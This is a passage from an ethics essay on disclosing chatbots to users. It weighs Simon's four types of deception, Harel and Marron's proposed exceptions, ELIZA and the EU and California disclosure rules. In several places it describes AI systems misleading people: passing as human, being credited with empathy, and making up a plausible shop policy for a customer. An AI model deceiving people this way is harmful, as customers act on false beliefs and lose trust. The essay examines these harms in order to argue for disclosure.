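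People who aren't told they are talking to a chatbot can still find out. Judith Simon, an ethicist at the University of Hamburg, argues in the Blog of the APA's *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* that they may then lose trust in the institution that used it, or in communication more widely. A company deciding whether to disclose should therefore weigh the sales it may lose by telling customers at the start against the trust it may lose if they find out later. Sales figures from calls in which customers never found out don't measure that loss of trust.

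### Objections to the duty

Harel and Marron ask if there are ethical settings in which someone should hide whether an agent is a human or a machine. Their suggestions include training people to deal with other people (as when a trainee therapist practises on a program), shows in which the puzzle is part of the entertainment, research, and testing a new system on someone who believes it is human. They set aside conflict, oppression and fraud, along with the question of who is real on social media and dating sites.

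Consent is possible in most of these settings. A trainee can agree beforehand that some of the patients will be programs, just as Turing's interrogator agrees to play, and a theatre audience consents by buying tickets. When research depends on a false belief, researchers can't reveal everything in advance, but participants can agree to the possibility of deception and learn the truth afterwards. Developing new systems is the hardest case because, even if the tester consents, the work may produce a better imitation for use on customers who have not.

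Harel and Marron also suggest that people may learn to live with not knowing, as they do with the gender of someone they know only through text. The comparison is weak where trust is at stake. A customer can't judge from a clerk's gender whether last month's advice still holds, but she has a reason to check if she learns that the clerk is a program.

Another objection is that knowing something is a machine may not change how people feel about it or what they think they owe it. Simon recalls that ELIZA's users credited it with intelligence and empathy even when they knew it was a simple program, and Walsh mentions that its creator's secretary asked to be left alone to talk to it. Like Turkle's nursing-home residents, these people could respond this way without a false belief about what they were talking to.

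This objection counts against relying on a label alone, but people who know they will be talking to a bot can at least decide whether to start. Walsh imagined a recorded message telling callers that they were about to talk to a bot and could press 1 for a real person. That choice is valuable even to someone who would have grown fond of the bot. The objection is stronger against periodic reminders, which have to change an attachment that may already have formed.

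A machine that truthfully identifies itself can still mislead people in other ways. Simon distinguishes four types of deception, and a label directly addresses only the first, in which people take a chatbot for a human. People may also credit AI with capacities such as empathy that she believes it lacks, believe false content such as a faked video, or treat a text generator as a search engine that retrieves existing documents.

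Simon calls all four deception whether or not anyone intended them. Intent affects blame, but the harm can be the same without it, and outsiders often can't prove intent. She compares this with treating a practice as discriminatory because of its unequal effects, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Her argument favours the European rule over California's bot law, because only the California law requires proof of intent.

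The best defence of disclosure comes from her own account of how the types connect. Someone who mistakes a chatbot for a psychotherapist will also expect it to understand and care, and may therefore believe what it tells them. Correcting the first mistake removes one cause of the others. The AI Act's separate duty to mark synthetic material deals with some false content. But a customer who asks about returning a coat would not learn from either measure whether the program had looked up the shop's policy or made up a plausible one.
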